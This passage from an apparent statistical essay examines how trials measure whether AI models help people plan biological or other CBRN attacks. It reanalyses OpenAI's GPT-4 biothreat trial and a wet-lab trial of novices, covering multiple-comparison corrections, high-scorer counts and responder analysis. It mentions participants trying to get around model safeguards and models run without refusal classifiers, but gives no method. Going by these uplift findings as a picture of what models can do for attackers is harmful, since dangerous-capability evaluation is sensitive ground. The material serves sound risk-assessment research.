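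On the earlier scale, where the mean is 5 and half the variance in one grader's scores is error, 1.7% of plans are truly better than 8 without AI. If AI lifts a random 5% of people to a true quality of 9 and does nothing for anyone else, that share nearly quadruples, to 6.6%.

With a single grader, a nearly fourfold increase would look like an increase of about one half. In the control arm, 6.7% of plans would score above 8, mostly because of generous marks for plans that didn't deserve them. In the AI arm, only 10.1% would, because the undeserved high marks would remain and some excellent plans would be marked down. Averaging the scores of four graders would raise the apparent increase to about 2.5-fold.

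So if grading is unreliable, sceptics have a strong argument against claim (a), that a particular standout succeeded because of AI. But a null result is then also less reassuring for claim (c), which compares how many people in each arm score very high.

Error that favours the AI arm can create an excess of high scorers even when AI has had no effect. Graders introduce this error when they give credit for style, or when they recognise AI prose and mark it up. Measuring results with instruments, as Hong and colleagues mostly did in the laboratory, avoids both problems.

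A difference in random grading error can by itself produce equal averages but more high scorers with AI, the pattern expected from tail uplift. Suppose AI has no effect and nobody is biased, but four graders mark each control plan and only one marks each AI plan. Both arms will average 5, but about 2.9% of the control plans will score above 8, compared with 6.7% of the AI plans, because single marks are more scattered than averages of four. Before counting high scores, researchers need to give both arms the same number of graders, from the same pool and under the same procedure.

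## Does counting high scorers show an effect that the average misses?

OpenAI analysed its January 2024 trial of GPT-4 both by comparing average scores and by counting high scorers. The trial included 50 biology experts and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use the internet alone and 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4. The experts given GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students given GPT-4 used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards, so any difference between the experts' and students' results may be partly due to the model version.

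Each participant did five written tasks in random order, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody's answers would add up to a single plan. A blinded outside expert marked the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. A second expert confirmed the marks, and an automated grader also checked them. Confirming marks is probably a weaker safeguard than marking independently, since the second expert may be reluctant to overrule the first.

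Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41, though OpenAI suspected that people searching the web had written down less of what they found. GPT-4 did not save time, and innovation scores were low throughout. None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, but OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only test.

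OpenAI then treated an accuracy score of 8 as a threshold for increased concern and counted how many people reached it. More people did so with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again no difference was significant. An appendix gives the results for other cut-offs. Very few people scored 9 or 10 on any task except ideation, so there was little to compare at those cut-offs. Cut-offs of 7 and 8 gave similar results. Experts passed more often with GPT-4, and when OpenAI added up each person's passes over the five tasks, the effect was moderately large but still not significant.

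OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". Marcus replied that the same data gave plenty of reason for concern. He made three statistical points, about the correction, the experts' results on all five tasks, and the number of experts who passed one of those tasks.

### Was the correction wrong?

Researchers who run many tests will probably get some false positives. If AI has no effect and they run ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, they have about a 40% chance of getting at least one. With fifty tests, the chance is about 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For ten tests, each p-value has to fall below 0.005 instead of 0.05 to count as significant, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less.

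A stricter significance threshold makes real effects harder to detect. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a single test at a threshold of 0.05, that chance falls to about 46% at 0.005. OpenAI compared the arms on five measures, for five tasks and in two groups, which makes fifty comparisons. A full correction for fifty comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.001 and the chance of detection to about 27%.

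Marcus replied that the correction is meant for "fishing expeditions", in which a scientist tries many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and reports whichever one works. He argued that OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether an LLM makes people more accurate, so it needed only one test. In his view, by correcting anyway, OpenAI underreported a result it should have treated as significant.

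This is his best point. The correction was reasonable for claims about single tasks, such as a claim that GPT-4 helps experts with acquisition. But failing to find a significant effect on any one task is weak evidence about whether people did better overall. Adding each person's five accuracy scores into one total reduces the noise and addresses the question most readers had. Walsh went a little too far in writing that the results would have been significant without the correction, because OpenAI's footnote covers only total accuracy.

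"This difference" in the footnote could mean the experts' gain, the students' or both together, but it is very unlikely to mean the students' alone. With 25 people per arm, the students' gain of 0.25 would be significant in a one-sided test (one that looks only for improvement) only if the standard deviation of people's average scores was at most about half a point on a ten-point scale. The experts' gain of 0.88 would be significant with a standard deviation of up to about 1.9, which is much more believable.

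Even so, OpenAI could have tested whether an LLM makes people more accurate in more than one way. It could have tested the experts, the students or everyone, and it could have measured completeness instead of accuracy. A fair correction for testing two groups would be mild, with a threshold of 0.025, but the footnote gives no p-value, as Marcus rightly complained, so readers can't tell from it whether the result would meet that threshold.

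Statisticians disagree about when to correct for multiple comparisons. *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) opposes routine correction, on the grounds that reducing false positives means missing more real effects and that scientists should not assume chance is the first explanation for what they observe. VanderWeele and Mathur (2018), in *Some Desirable Properties of the Bonferroni Correction*, accept that the method is conservative and that more powerful alternatives exist, but still see value in reporting results by its standard, perhaps alongside others. The best-known alternative, Holm's method, would not have made any of OpenAI's individual comparisons significant, because it first tests the smallest p-value against the Bonferroni threshold and stops if that one fails.

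For studies of harmful uplift, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends lenient corrections and warns that Bonferroni "can hide real risks". It also recommends reporting the raw and corrected p-values, with effect sizes and confidence intervals. If OpenAI had done this for total accuracy, much of the argument over the footnote would have been unnecessary.

If Marcus is right about total accuracy, though, this is evidence that the average went up. It does not support the idea that the average hides a few people whom AI helps a great deal. For evidence of that, we have to look at his other two points.

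### Five tasks out of five

Experts with GPT-4 did better than experts without it on all five tasks. Marcus compared this to flipping five coins and getting five tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%. He concluded that the result is significant "even by that crude measure".

The calculation assumes that a different set of experts did each task, but the same 50 people did all five. If the AI arm happened to get more of the able researchers, that arm would tend to score higher on every task, with or without GPT-4. A grader's preference for the style of chatbot answers could also affect all five results.

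How much this matters depends on how closely a person's scores on different tasks are related. If the correlation between any two tasks is 0.2, the AI arm has about a 1 in 13 chance of leading on all five by luck. If it is 0.5, the chance is 1 in 6. (Both figures assume that average scores follow bell curves and that every pair of tasks is equally correlated.)

Marcus also noticed the pattern after seeing both groups' results, and he would presumably have been just as worried if the students had led on all five tasks. The chance that either group leads on every task is about 15% at the lower correlation and 31% at the higher one, so the five wins are much weaker evidence than a 1 in 32 result would be. They also largely repeat the evidence from total accuracy, since a group that leads on all five tasks also has a higher total. A test on each person's total is better because it accounts for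 the same people doing every task.

### Four experts against one

The third point is closest to the argument about hidden standouts. On the formulation task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. Marcus wrote that, on one interpretation, experts were four times more likely to succeed with an LLM, and he found it shocking that neither OpenAI nor the media had mentioned this.

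Five experts passed in total. If GPT-4 made no difference, the same five would have passed in either arm, and by Fisher's exact test, random assignment would have put at least four of them in the AI arm about 17% of the time. OpenAI used Barnard's test, which often gives a smaller p-value for small counts like these, and still found no significant difference. The observed ratio is 4, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 33. If one of the four had been in the other arm, the counts would have been 3 and 2, a difference that probably would have drawn no attention.

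Formulation was also one of ten comparisons, because each of the two groups did five tasks. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 17% chance of producing a result this extreme, at least one would do so about 85% of the time. That figure is an upper limit, because counts can only be whole numbers and so a p-value of 0.17 or less comes up in fewer than 17% of comparisons. If one person in ten passes each task with or without AI, the chance of at least one such result in ten comparisons is about 60%. We should therefore expect to find a gap like the one on formulation somewhere in the table even if GPT-4 was useless.

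"Succeed" is also too strong a word for a score of 8. OpenAI took only a 10 as a sign that the step would work, and very few people scored 9 or higher on this task.

Even if the effect was real, the counts would not show that GPT-4 helped a few experts more than the rest. If scores on a task follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and 4% of experts reach 8 without AI, then raising everyone's score by 0.88 points would increase that share to 9.5%. In a group of 25, at least four people would then reach 8 about one time in five. The four high scores could easily have come from the same modest improvement for everyone that shows up in the average, without AI having a larger effect at the top.

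### The garden of forking paths

Marcus read a published table and pointed out what struck him. He did not run dozens of tests and hide the failures, so it may seem unfair to hold the other comparisons against him, especially since he had a sensible question in mind before he looked.

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains why this defence fails. It distinguishes fishing, in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best one, from running a single test that would have been different if the data had come out differently. Researchers accused of fishing often reply, truthfully, that they ran only one analysis. But a p-value depends on what would happen if the study were repeated. If researchers would have seen different patterns in those repetitions and chosen different tests because of them, the chance of finding something significant is higher than the p-value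 implies.

A researcher can fix a hypothesis in advance and still leave open which comparison will count as support for it. One of Gelman and Loken's examples is Daryl Bem's claim to have found extrasensory perception in college students. In one experiment, 100 students guessed the future position of pictures on a screen and beat chance for erotic pictures but not for others. Bem said he had predicted this. Gelman and Loken had no reason to doubt his account of his motives, but they pointed out that many other results would also have fitted his theory. If the students had done better with the other pictures, the erotic ones could have been a distraction. If they had improved during the session, that could have been learning, and if they had got worse, fatigue.

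The same is true of the hypothesis that an LLM helps people plan biological attacks. OpenAI considers cut-offs from 7 to 10 in its appendix, and with five tasks and two groups that gives forty possible counts for accuracy alone. If the students had shown the largest gap, a worried reader could have said that GPT-4 turns amateurs into experts. (OpenAI did observe that on magnification and formulation, GPT-4 brought the students up to the level of experts working without it.) If the gap had been on acquisition, the reader could have said that AI removes the first practical obstacle. A reader can find a plausible story like these for almost any set of results.

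The problem of forking paths also applies to people who want to dismiss an effect, because they can choose a stricter correction, a cut-off that hardly anyone reaches, or an analysis that leaves out an inconvenient participant. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the results for several cut-offs and disclosing the unfavourable result about total accuracy.

Readers needn't ignore patterns they didn't expect. Gelman and Loken think it entirely reasonable for scientists to refine their hypotheses after seeing the data, but it is a mistake to treat the p-value of a refined hypothesis as if nobody had looked first. Gelman's own view of how much to worry has changed. Gelman (2014) noted in *In one of life’s horrible ironies, I wrote a paper* that he had co-written an article on why researchers usually don't have to worry about multiple comparisons, and that he now spends lots of time worrying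 about them.

### Why striking estimates are usually too large

A result chosen because it is striking will also tend to exaggerate the effect, even when the effect is real. In small trials, noise has pushed up most of the estimates that stand out, just as it pushed up the score of a top scorer who does worse on a retest.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, calculate how large this exaggeration is for results selected for statistical significance. If a study has 80% power, its significant estimates are on average only 12% too large. The exaggeration becomes serious when power falls below 50%. Below about 10% power, a significant result also has a substantial chance of being in the wrong direction.

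Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else. The gap of 8 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.015). But earlier research on births had found that such differences are usually around 1 point or less, which is far too small to study with a survey of this size. If the true gap were 1 point, a significant result would overstate it about eightfold on average and would have a 19% chance of having the wrong sign.

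Suppose GPT-4 really doubles the share of experts who pass each task, from 4% to 8%. With 25 experts per arm, there is about a 10% chance that on a given task at least four pass with GPT-4 and at most one passes without it. Across ten independent comparisons, there is about a 65% chance that this happens at least once. A reader who picks out that task will report at least a fourfold increase when the truth is a doubling. So even if GPT-4 does help experts, the fourfold figure is not a reliable estimate of how much.

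These calculations depend on a guess about the true effect, which is what is in dispute. In *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, Lakens (2025) reports with surprise that Gelman has since said they have "rhetorical value" but that he wouldn't use them in practice, although the 2014 article urged researchers to run them both before and after collecting data. Lakens's criticism is a good reason not to shrink Marcus's fourfold increase by an exact factor, but it doesn't affect the more basic point that the largest of several noisy estimates is too large on average.

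### A threshold chosen in advance

These objections apply only to choosing a count after seeing the results. People who worry about rare successes can fairly reply that claim (c) is about how many people reach a very high score, so counting those who reach a threshold fixed beforehand tests it more directly than comparing averages does.

Marcus himself called the threshold of 8 "arbitrary" and warned that thresholds discard information, since a 7 counts the same as a 1. If AI helps everyone a little, the loss is large. With a threshold that about 4% of people reach, counting high scorers gives roughly as much information as comparing averages among a fifth as many people, so OpenAI's 25 experts per arm would be equivalent to about five.

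If AI instead produces rare jumps, counting is the better method. Suppose scores on a ten-point scale have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and AI lifts a random 5% of people to a 10 and does nothing for the rest. The average goes up by only a quarter of a point. Researchers would need about five times as many people to detect this by comparing averages as they would by counting scores above 9.5. Supporters of the argument about hidden standouts expect rare jumps, so it makes sense for them to ask for counts.

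The choice of threshold still needs a reason. OpenAI said that scores approaching 10 also merit concern, which could justify a threshold of 7 or 9 as easily as 8. A higher threshold is closer to real success, but too few people may reach it for the trial to show an effect, as happened at 9 and 10.

What the researchers add up also matters. In one analysis, OpenAI totalled each person's passes over the five tasks and compared the arms. In that analysis, one expert who passes all five tasks counts as much as five experts who pass one each, although the first is much closer to succeeding from beginning to end. Researchers who care about complete attempts should probably decide beforehand to count the people who pass every stage.

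*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers name one primary outcome, or one combined score with a justified weighting, before the experiment begins. If they have to change it after seeing the data, they should report both analyses. Marcus similarly called for a follow-up with more experts and "a single preregistered test with no Bonferroni correction". Preregistering a test means putting it on record before collecting the data. A single test needs no correction, so this would also settle the argument about Bonferroni.

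Later studies have only partly shifted toward counting high scorers. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse requests. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) presents the results as pass rates. A pass rate counts people or answers above a threshold, so it is closer to claim (c) than an average score is.

A much larger study set its thresholds before collecting data but did not use them to compare high scorers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Amazon in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. The main test compared average scores. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be significant after a Bonferroni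 correction and cover at least 10% of the scale, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. The correction was appropriate for this test because a single measure out of many could trigger the finding. Only the radiological plans met the standard.

Gupta and colleagues also set a threshold for high ratings. They would treat the model as giving expert-level instruction if at least 10% of ratings reached that level. In biology, 19% did. The ratings covered only work done with the model, so they cannot show that AI made excellent plans more common without the corresponding share for people using a search engine. A test of claim (c) needs a threshold fixed in advance and a control arm held to the same threshold.

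Researchers should also decide in advance how to treat a standout participant's score. In a small trial with novices, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared an early version of the Beam model with an existing model, Kimi K3. The report mentions a "significant outlier" and a small sample, and then concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. But a small sample with an outlier leaves the result uncertain, and a comparison between two models cannot by itself show that neither helps. If one extreme score is enough to make researchers set a result aside, the trial could never have detected the rare jumps in performance that worry people. A rule fixed before the trial would stop people from discarding such a score just because it is inconvenient, or building a case on it just because it is striking.

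## Can a trial show whom the AI helped?

A threshold fixed in advance can show that more people succeeded with AI, but not which of them would have failed without it. Hong and colleagues looked for those people, the responders of claim (b), in their laboratory trial.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people from around Boston, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Each participant worked alone on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The middle three made up the core sequence, which models how someone might produce a virus from its genetic code. The virus used in the trial was harmless. Staff told participants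 what to achieve but not how.

All participants took a four-hour course on using LLMs before the random assignment. The AI arm could then use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. Most of these models dated from mid-2025, since GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The control arm used the internet with LLMs blocked. Four of its 76 members later reported using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

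Instruments measured most outcomes, so grading is less of a worry here than in the trials of written plans. Participants submitted samples under secret codes, and the two couriers who knew who was in which arm took no part in the assessment. Staff mixed samples from both arms before testing them. However, participants knew which arm they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried.

| Task | Internet-only | AI | Ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
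|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |

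The p-values are one-sided, so they test only whether AI helped. The primary outcome, in the last row, depends on only nine people who finished, four with AI and five without. Active Site concedes in its summary that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". If two more people in the AI arm had finished, that arm would have led 6 to 5.

Cell culture provides the best evidence of a benefit. The AI arm succeeded about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without (p = 0.025). But using AI may have affected who kept coming, so these two groups may be less comparable than the arms originally assigned. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks.

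AI users also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI arm for 21 of them. These 21 comparisons largely repeat one another, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones in that task, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, they estimated 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). That estimate is above 1 even though fewer AI users finished, because the model also uses people's results on the individual tasks. The analysis was post-hoc but sensible given how few people finished.

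Hong and colleagues conclude that the upper limit probably rules out an average effect on individual tasks of more than about 2.6-fold. A much larger effect on a few people would still be consistent with that limit. Suppose everyone has a 6.6% chance of completing the core sequence without AI, and AI multiplies that chance by ten for one person in twenty and does nothing for the rest. The average chance would rise by a factor of 1.45, well inside the range. The average would be the same if AI raised everyone's chance by 45%.

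### The search for responders

If AI helps one kind of person more than another, the gap in results between the arms should be wider among people of that kind. A trait that changes the size of an effect is called a moderator. Researchers usually look for one with an interaction test, which checks whether the gap varies with the trait by more than chance would explain. Hong and colleagues ran these tests only on cell culture, and they chose the three traits below before they learned who was in which arm.

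| Trait | Change in AI's effect per standard deviation of the trait (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Non-verbal reasoning | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.90 |
| Prior biology experience | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.27 |
| Prior experience with LLMs | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.12 |

A value of 1 in the middle column would mean that AI helps people equally whatever their level of the trait. None of the three results is significant, and Hong and colleagues report finding no subgroup in which the effect was substantially different.

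The intervals are very wide, though. Across the whole trial, AI multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by about 1.8. If the true value for reasoning were 2.27, the top of its interval, AI would multiply the odds by about 4 for someone one standard deviation above the average and slightly reduce them for someone one standard deviation below. If it were 0.39, the bottom of the interval, the weaker reasoners would gain the most. The data fit both possibilities, so the p-value of 0.90 is not strong evidence that reasoning makes no difference.

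The reasoning scores are also limited because participants took the test only at the end of the study. There are scores for 127 people, and most of those who dropped out are probably missing. Those who took the test averaged about 115, compared with 100 in the general population, so there are few weak reasoners to compare with the strong ones.

Each additional standard deviation of reasoning ability roughly doubled the odds of succeeding at cell culture, by a factor of 1.95 without AI and 1.84 with it. These estimates are nearly the same, and a direct comparison found almost no difference between them. The first was statistically significant and the second was not, but that doesn't show that AI makes reasoning ability matter less. A person who succeeds with AI is likely to be a good reasoner, and good reasoners also did well without it.

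Users experienced with LLMs gained less, which is the opposite of what you would expect if skilled users benefit most. This result was the closest of the three to significance, but it could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues also relied on self-reported experience, and someone who has used chatbots for years may still be bad at questioning the chatbots' answers.

### Why a failed search proves little

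Interaction tests need far more people than tests of an average effect, which is the difference between two group means. To test a moderator that splits people into equal halves, researchers estimate that difference in each half and subtract one estimate from the other. Halving the number of people doubles the variance of each estimate, and the subtraction doubles it again. Because the variance is four times as large, researchers need about four times as many people to detect an interaction the same size as the average effect.

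For example, AI might raise scores by 4 points on average, with a gain of 6 points in one half of the participants and 2 points in the other. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point average would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the 4-point difference between the halves. If the gains were 5 and 3, the difference would be only 2 points, and researchers would need sixteen times as many people to have an 80% chance of detecting it as they would to have the same chance of detecting the average.

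The argument about hidden standouts concerns far fewer than half the participants. If a trait marks out one person in twenty, an arm of 77 will include about four of them. An interaction test could detect the effect on those four only if it were enormous and the researchers had measured the right trait. The three traits Hong and colleagues measured were reasonable choices, but persistence or skill at spotting wrong answers might matter more.

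A trial can be large enough to show an average effect and still show almost nothing about who benefits. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which is not about biology, five researchers tried to reproduce the results of 20 papers, with and without AI. The average benefit was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to seriously examine whether AI helped only in some fields.

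The laboratory trial's failure to find responders is therefore weak evidence that none exist. It does count against one simple version of the argument, in which AI gives an overwhelming advantage to anyone clever or well prepared. If AI gave such people that advantage in cell culture, even this trial would probably have shown signs of it.

### People who used AI more

Heavy users of the LLMs were not clearly more successful at cell culture. An increase of one standard deviation in tokens per session multiplied the odds of success by 1.39 (0.71 to 2.73), and the same increase in images uploaded multiplied them by 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52).

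These figures are weaker evidence than the comparison between the arms, because nobody randomly assigned people to use the LLMs heavily or lightly. Someone whose cells keep dying has more to ask about than someone whose first attempt works, so heavy use may be a sign of trouble. In that case, AI could help its heaviest users a great deal even if they did no better than the rest. Or the most motivated people may use every tool more, and would do well with any of them. The two effects could cancel out. The image counts also leave out any images people uploaded to Claude, and Claude accounted for about a quarter of the tokens.

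The conversations are more informative than how much participants used the AI. Rodriguez and colleagues compared chat transcripts with laboratory notebooks for the cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right components before starting work at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI arm as having requested the correct materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found only 29 whose last attempt used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

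The models' wrong advice may have made some participants do worse. The success rate for cloning was slightly lower with AI than without it, which could mean that AI made little difference to anyone, or that good advice helped some people succeed while bad advice caused a few more to fail. Rodriguez and colleagues' count cannot show which explanation is right, because the people who chose the wrong components might have done the same with a search engine.

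### How many people could AI have helped?

A trial with two arms shows each person's result with AI or without it, but not both. For a task with a pass mark, there are four kinds of people: those who would pass either way, only with AI, only without it, or not at all. AI helps the people who would pass only with it and harms those who would pass only without it.

Let p1 be the share who pass with AI and p0 the share who pass without it. The first consists of the people who pass either way plus those whom AI helps. The second consists of the people who pass either way plus those whom AI harms. Subtracting one from the other gives:

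share helped − share harmed = p1 − p0

A trial estimates the right-hand side, but many pairs of numbers have the same difference. There are limits, however. The share helped must be at least p1 − p0, since the share harmed can't be negative. It can't be more than p1, because everyone AI helps passes with AI, or more than 1 − p0, because everyone AI helps would fail without it. So:

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ share helped ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

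For cell culture, p1 is 68.8% and p0 is 55.3%, so AI helped at least 13.6% of people (using the unrounded rates) and at most 44.7%. Here are the two extremes for 100 people.

| What would happen | Fewest helped | Most helped |
|---|---|---|
| Pass either way | 55 | 24 |
| Pass only with AI | 14 | 45 |
| Pass only without AI | 0 | 31 |
| Fail either way | 31 | 0 |

In both columns, 69 people pass with AI and 55 pass without it. AI harms nobody in one column and nearly a third of the people who use it in the other, but no analysis of the pass rates alone can distinguish the two cases.

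For the core sequence, p1 is 5.2% and p0 is 6.6%, so the share helped is between 0 and 5.2%. At the upper limit, all four people who finished with AI would have failed without it, and AI would have stopped everyone who could have finished alone. That is hard to believe, but AI might plausibly have made the difference for two of the four while distracting or misleading a few others. The trial therefore does not rule out responders. It could show at most that they are a small minority, which people who worry about rare successes already assume.

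These limits assume the observed rates are exact. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate from about 2% to 13%, so AI could be helping as many as 13% of novices to finish. The lower limit for cell culture is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the gap between the arms runs from −1.8 to 28.1 percentage points, so the true gap could be zero, in which case AI may have helped nobody.

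Knowing more about the participants can narrow the range. Suppose half of them are well prepared and pass 90% of the time with or without AI, while the other half pass 21% of the time without it and 48% with it. The overall rates are close to those for cell culture. AI could have helped at most 10% of the well-prepared half, since only 10% of them fail without it, and at most 48% of the others, since only 48% of them pass with it. The upper limit for the whole group falls from about 45% to 29%.

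Some statistical software takes this approach much further. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes "uplift modeling", a machine-learning technique that estimates how an effect varies with people's recorded characteristics. A company can use it to decide whom to target, for example. (The name is unrelated to uplift in AI safety.) The technique still estimates an average for people who look alike in the records. Two students with the same degree and test scores will get the same estimate, even if AI helps one and misleads the other.

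### Helped once, or helped every time?

Even if researchers could see how each person would do both with and without AI, the people who passed only with AI might not be a special group of responders. Suppose all the novices are equally able, AI raises everyone's chance of passing cell culture from 55.3% to 68.8%, and a person's luck with AI is unrelated to the luck they would have had without it. Then about 31% of them would pass only with AI, and about 17% would pass only without it. If they all tried again, different people would fall into each group.

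So the share of participants the AI helped is not the same as the share with a lasting talent for using AI. The distinction doesn't affect the total number of successes, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know whether some recognisable kind of person is especially dangerous with an LLM. To find out, researchers would need to watch the same people do several equivalent tasks with AI and several without it. This is difficult in a laboratory because someone who learns a technique from a chatbot still knows it when working without one.

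### Does AI spread people's scores out?

When a task has a range of scores, the trial contains a further clue. If AI adds the same number of points to everyone's score, the mean rises but the scatter stays the same. If it adds a lot to a few scores and nothing to the rest, the scatter usually grows. Call a person's score without AI Y0 and their score with it Y1, so that Y1 is Y0 plus the effect of AI on that person. Then:

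Var(Y1) = Var(Y0) + Var(effect) + 2Cov(Y0, effect)

Var is the variance, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if people who score well without AI also gain more from it and negative if they gain less. If AI has the same effect on everyone, the last two terms are zero and the variances are equal. So if the true variances in the two arms differ, AI must affect people differently. Unusually for evidence about individual effects, this doesn't require testing anyone twice.

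The two arms of a trial can have equal variances even if AI helps some participants more than others. If weaker participants gain more, the covariance between scores without AI and the effects of AI is negative and can cancel out the variance of the effects. Suppose scores without AI have a standard deviation of 2, and the effects have a standard deviation of 1. A correlation of only −0.25 between them would make the variance with AI 4 + 1 − 1 = 4, the same as without AI. In general, the standard deviation of the effects can be anywhere from the difference between the two arms' standard deviations to their sum. If both are 2, it can be anywhere from 0 to 4.

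The test also needs a lot of people. If the correlation in that example were zero, the standard deviation would rise from 2 to about 2.24. Researchers would need more than 600 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if the scores followed a bell curve.

In the invented trial from earlier, the standard deviation of the scores was 11 without AI and 21 with it. People look for this kind of difference as a sign of hidden responders, but here all of it comes from Ana's 95. If she would have scored 95 with or without AI, whichever arm she was assigned to would have had the wider scatter. A standard test of the two variances gives a p-value of about 0.07, but that test assumes the scores in each arm follow a bell curve and is very sensitive to extreme scores.

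Unequal scatter can also have ordinary causes. Noisier grading in one arm would produce it. So would an AI that raised everyone's score by 20%, since that adds more points to a high score than to a low one. People would then gain different numbers of points, but there would be no special group whom the AI helps.

None of this helps when the outcome is pass or fail. The variance of such an outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so the two variances add no information beyond the two pass rates. For cell culture, the pass rate was 55.3% without AI and 68.8% with it, which gives variances of 0.247 and 0.215. The variance is smaller with AI only because 68.8% is further from one half, so it doesn't show that AI made people more alike in ability. The number of steps each participant completed would be a better outcome to test, although people who finish a task have no further steps to gain.

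### What happened to responders in medicine

Doctors have argued about responders for much longer than AI researchers have. Comparisons with the control group failed to support several claims that a drug works for some people and not for others. People naturally draw this conclusion because they often see some patients improve greatly on a drug while others do not improve at all.

Stephen Senn, a medical statistician who has criticised this reasoning for years, uses trials of paracetamol for headache as an example. About 50 people in 100 are free of pain two hours after taking a placebo, compared with about 60 in 100 after taking the drug. These figures could arise even if paracetamol worked equally well for everyone, though many readers conclude that it works for 10 people in 100. If half of all untreated headaches end within two hours, and the chance of one ending in the next minute never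 changes, a drug that shortens every headache by a quarter would raise the figure to 60%. The 10 extra people would be those whose headaches were going to end shortly after the two-hour mark.

The same mistake is easy to make with any threshold in an AI trial, such as the score of 8 that four of OpenAI's experts reached on the formulation task.

*Evaluation of Differences in Individual Treatment Response in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* (Winkelbeiner et al., 2019) compared the scatter of outcomes with antipsychotic drugs and with a placebo in 52 trials with 15,360 patients. The scatter was slightly smaller with the drugs, by a ratio of 0.97 (95% interval 0.95 to 0.99). If the drugs worked very well for some patients and hardly at all for others, as psychiatrists widely believed, the scatter should have been larger with the drugs.

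This seriously weakened the belief, but it doesn't prove that the drugs help everyone equally. By the formula above, any true difference in variance means that the effects differ, and a smaller variance with the drug suggests that patients who would have done worst gained somewhat more. The variance test also can't rule out a large spread of individual effects offset by the right negative covariance, though that would be quite a coincidence.

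Exercise researchers made a cruder error, according to Atkinson and Batterham (2015) in *True and false interindividual differences in the physiological response to an intervention*. When some people improved much more than others after a training programme, researchers called those people responders without checking how much people's measurements vary when they don't train. Atkinson and Batterham recommended subtracting the variance of the changes in the control group from the variance in the exercise group and taking the square root. If the standard deviations are 5 with training and 4 without, the estimated spread of true individual effects is √(25 − 16) = 3. The method assumes that the effect of training is unrelated to the change a person would have shown anyway. When they and a colleague later pooled a dozen trials of exercise for weight loss, they estimated a spread of less than a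 kilogram, with an interval that included zero.

An uplift study without a control arm invites the same error, because the scores of people using AI would vary anyway.

Real responders do exist in medicine. Trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug, helps mainly patients whose tumours have unusually large amounts of a protein called HER2. Doctors know this because researchers had a biological reason to expect it, could measure the protein before treatment, and ran randomised trials in patients with high levels of it. The researchers did not identify this group by searching the results of a general trial for the patients who had done best.

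### Testing power users directly

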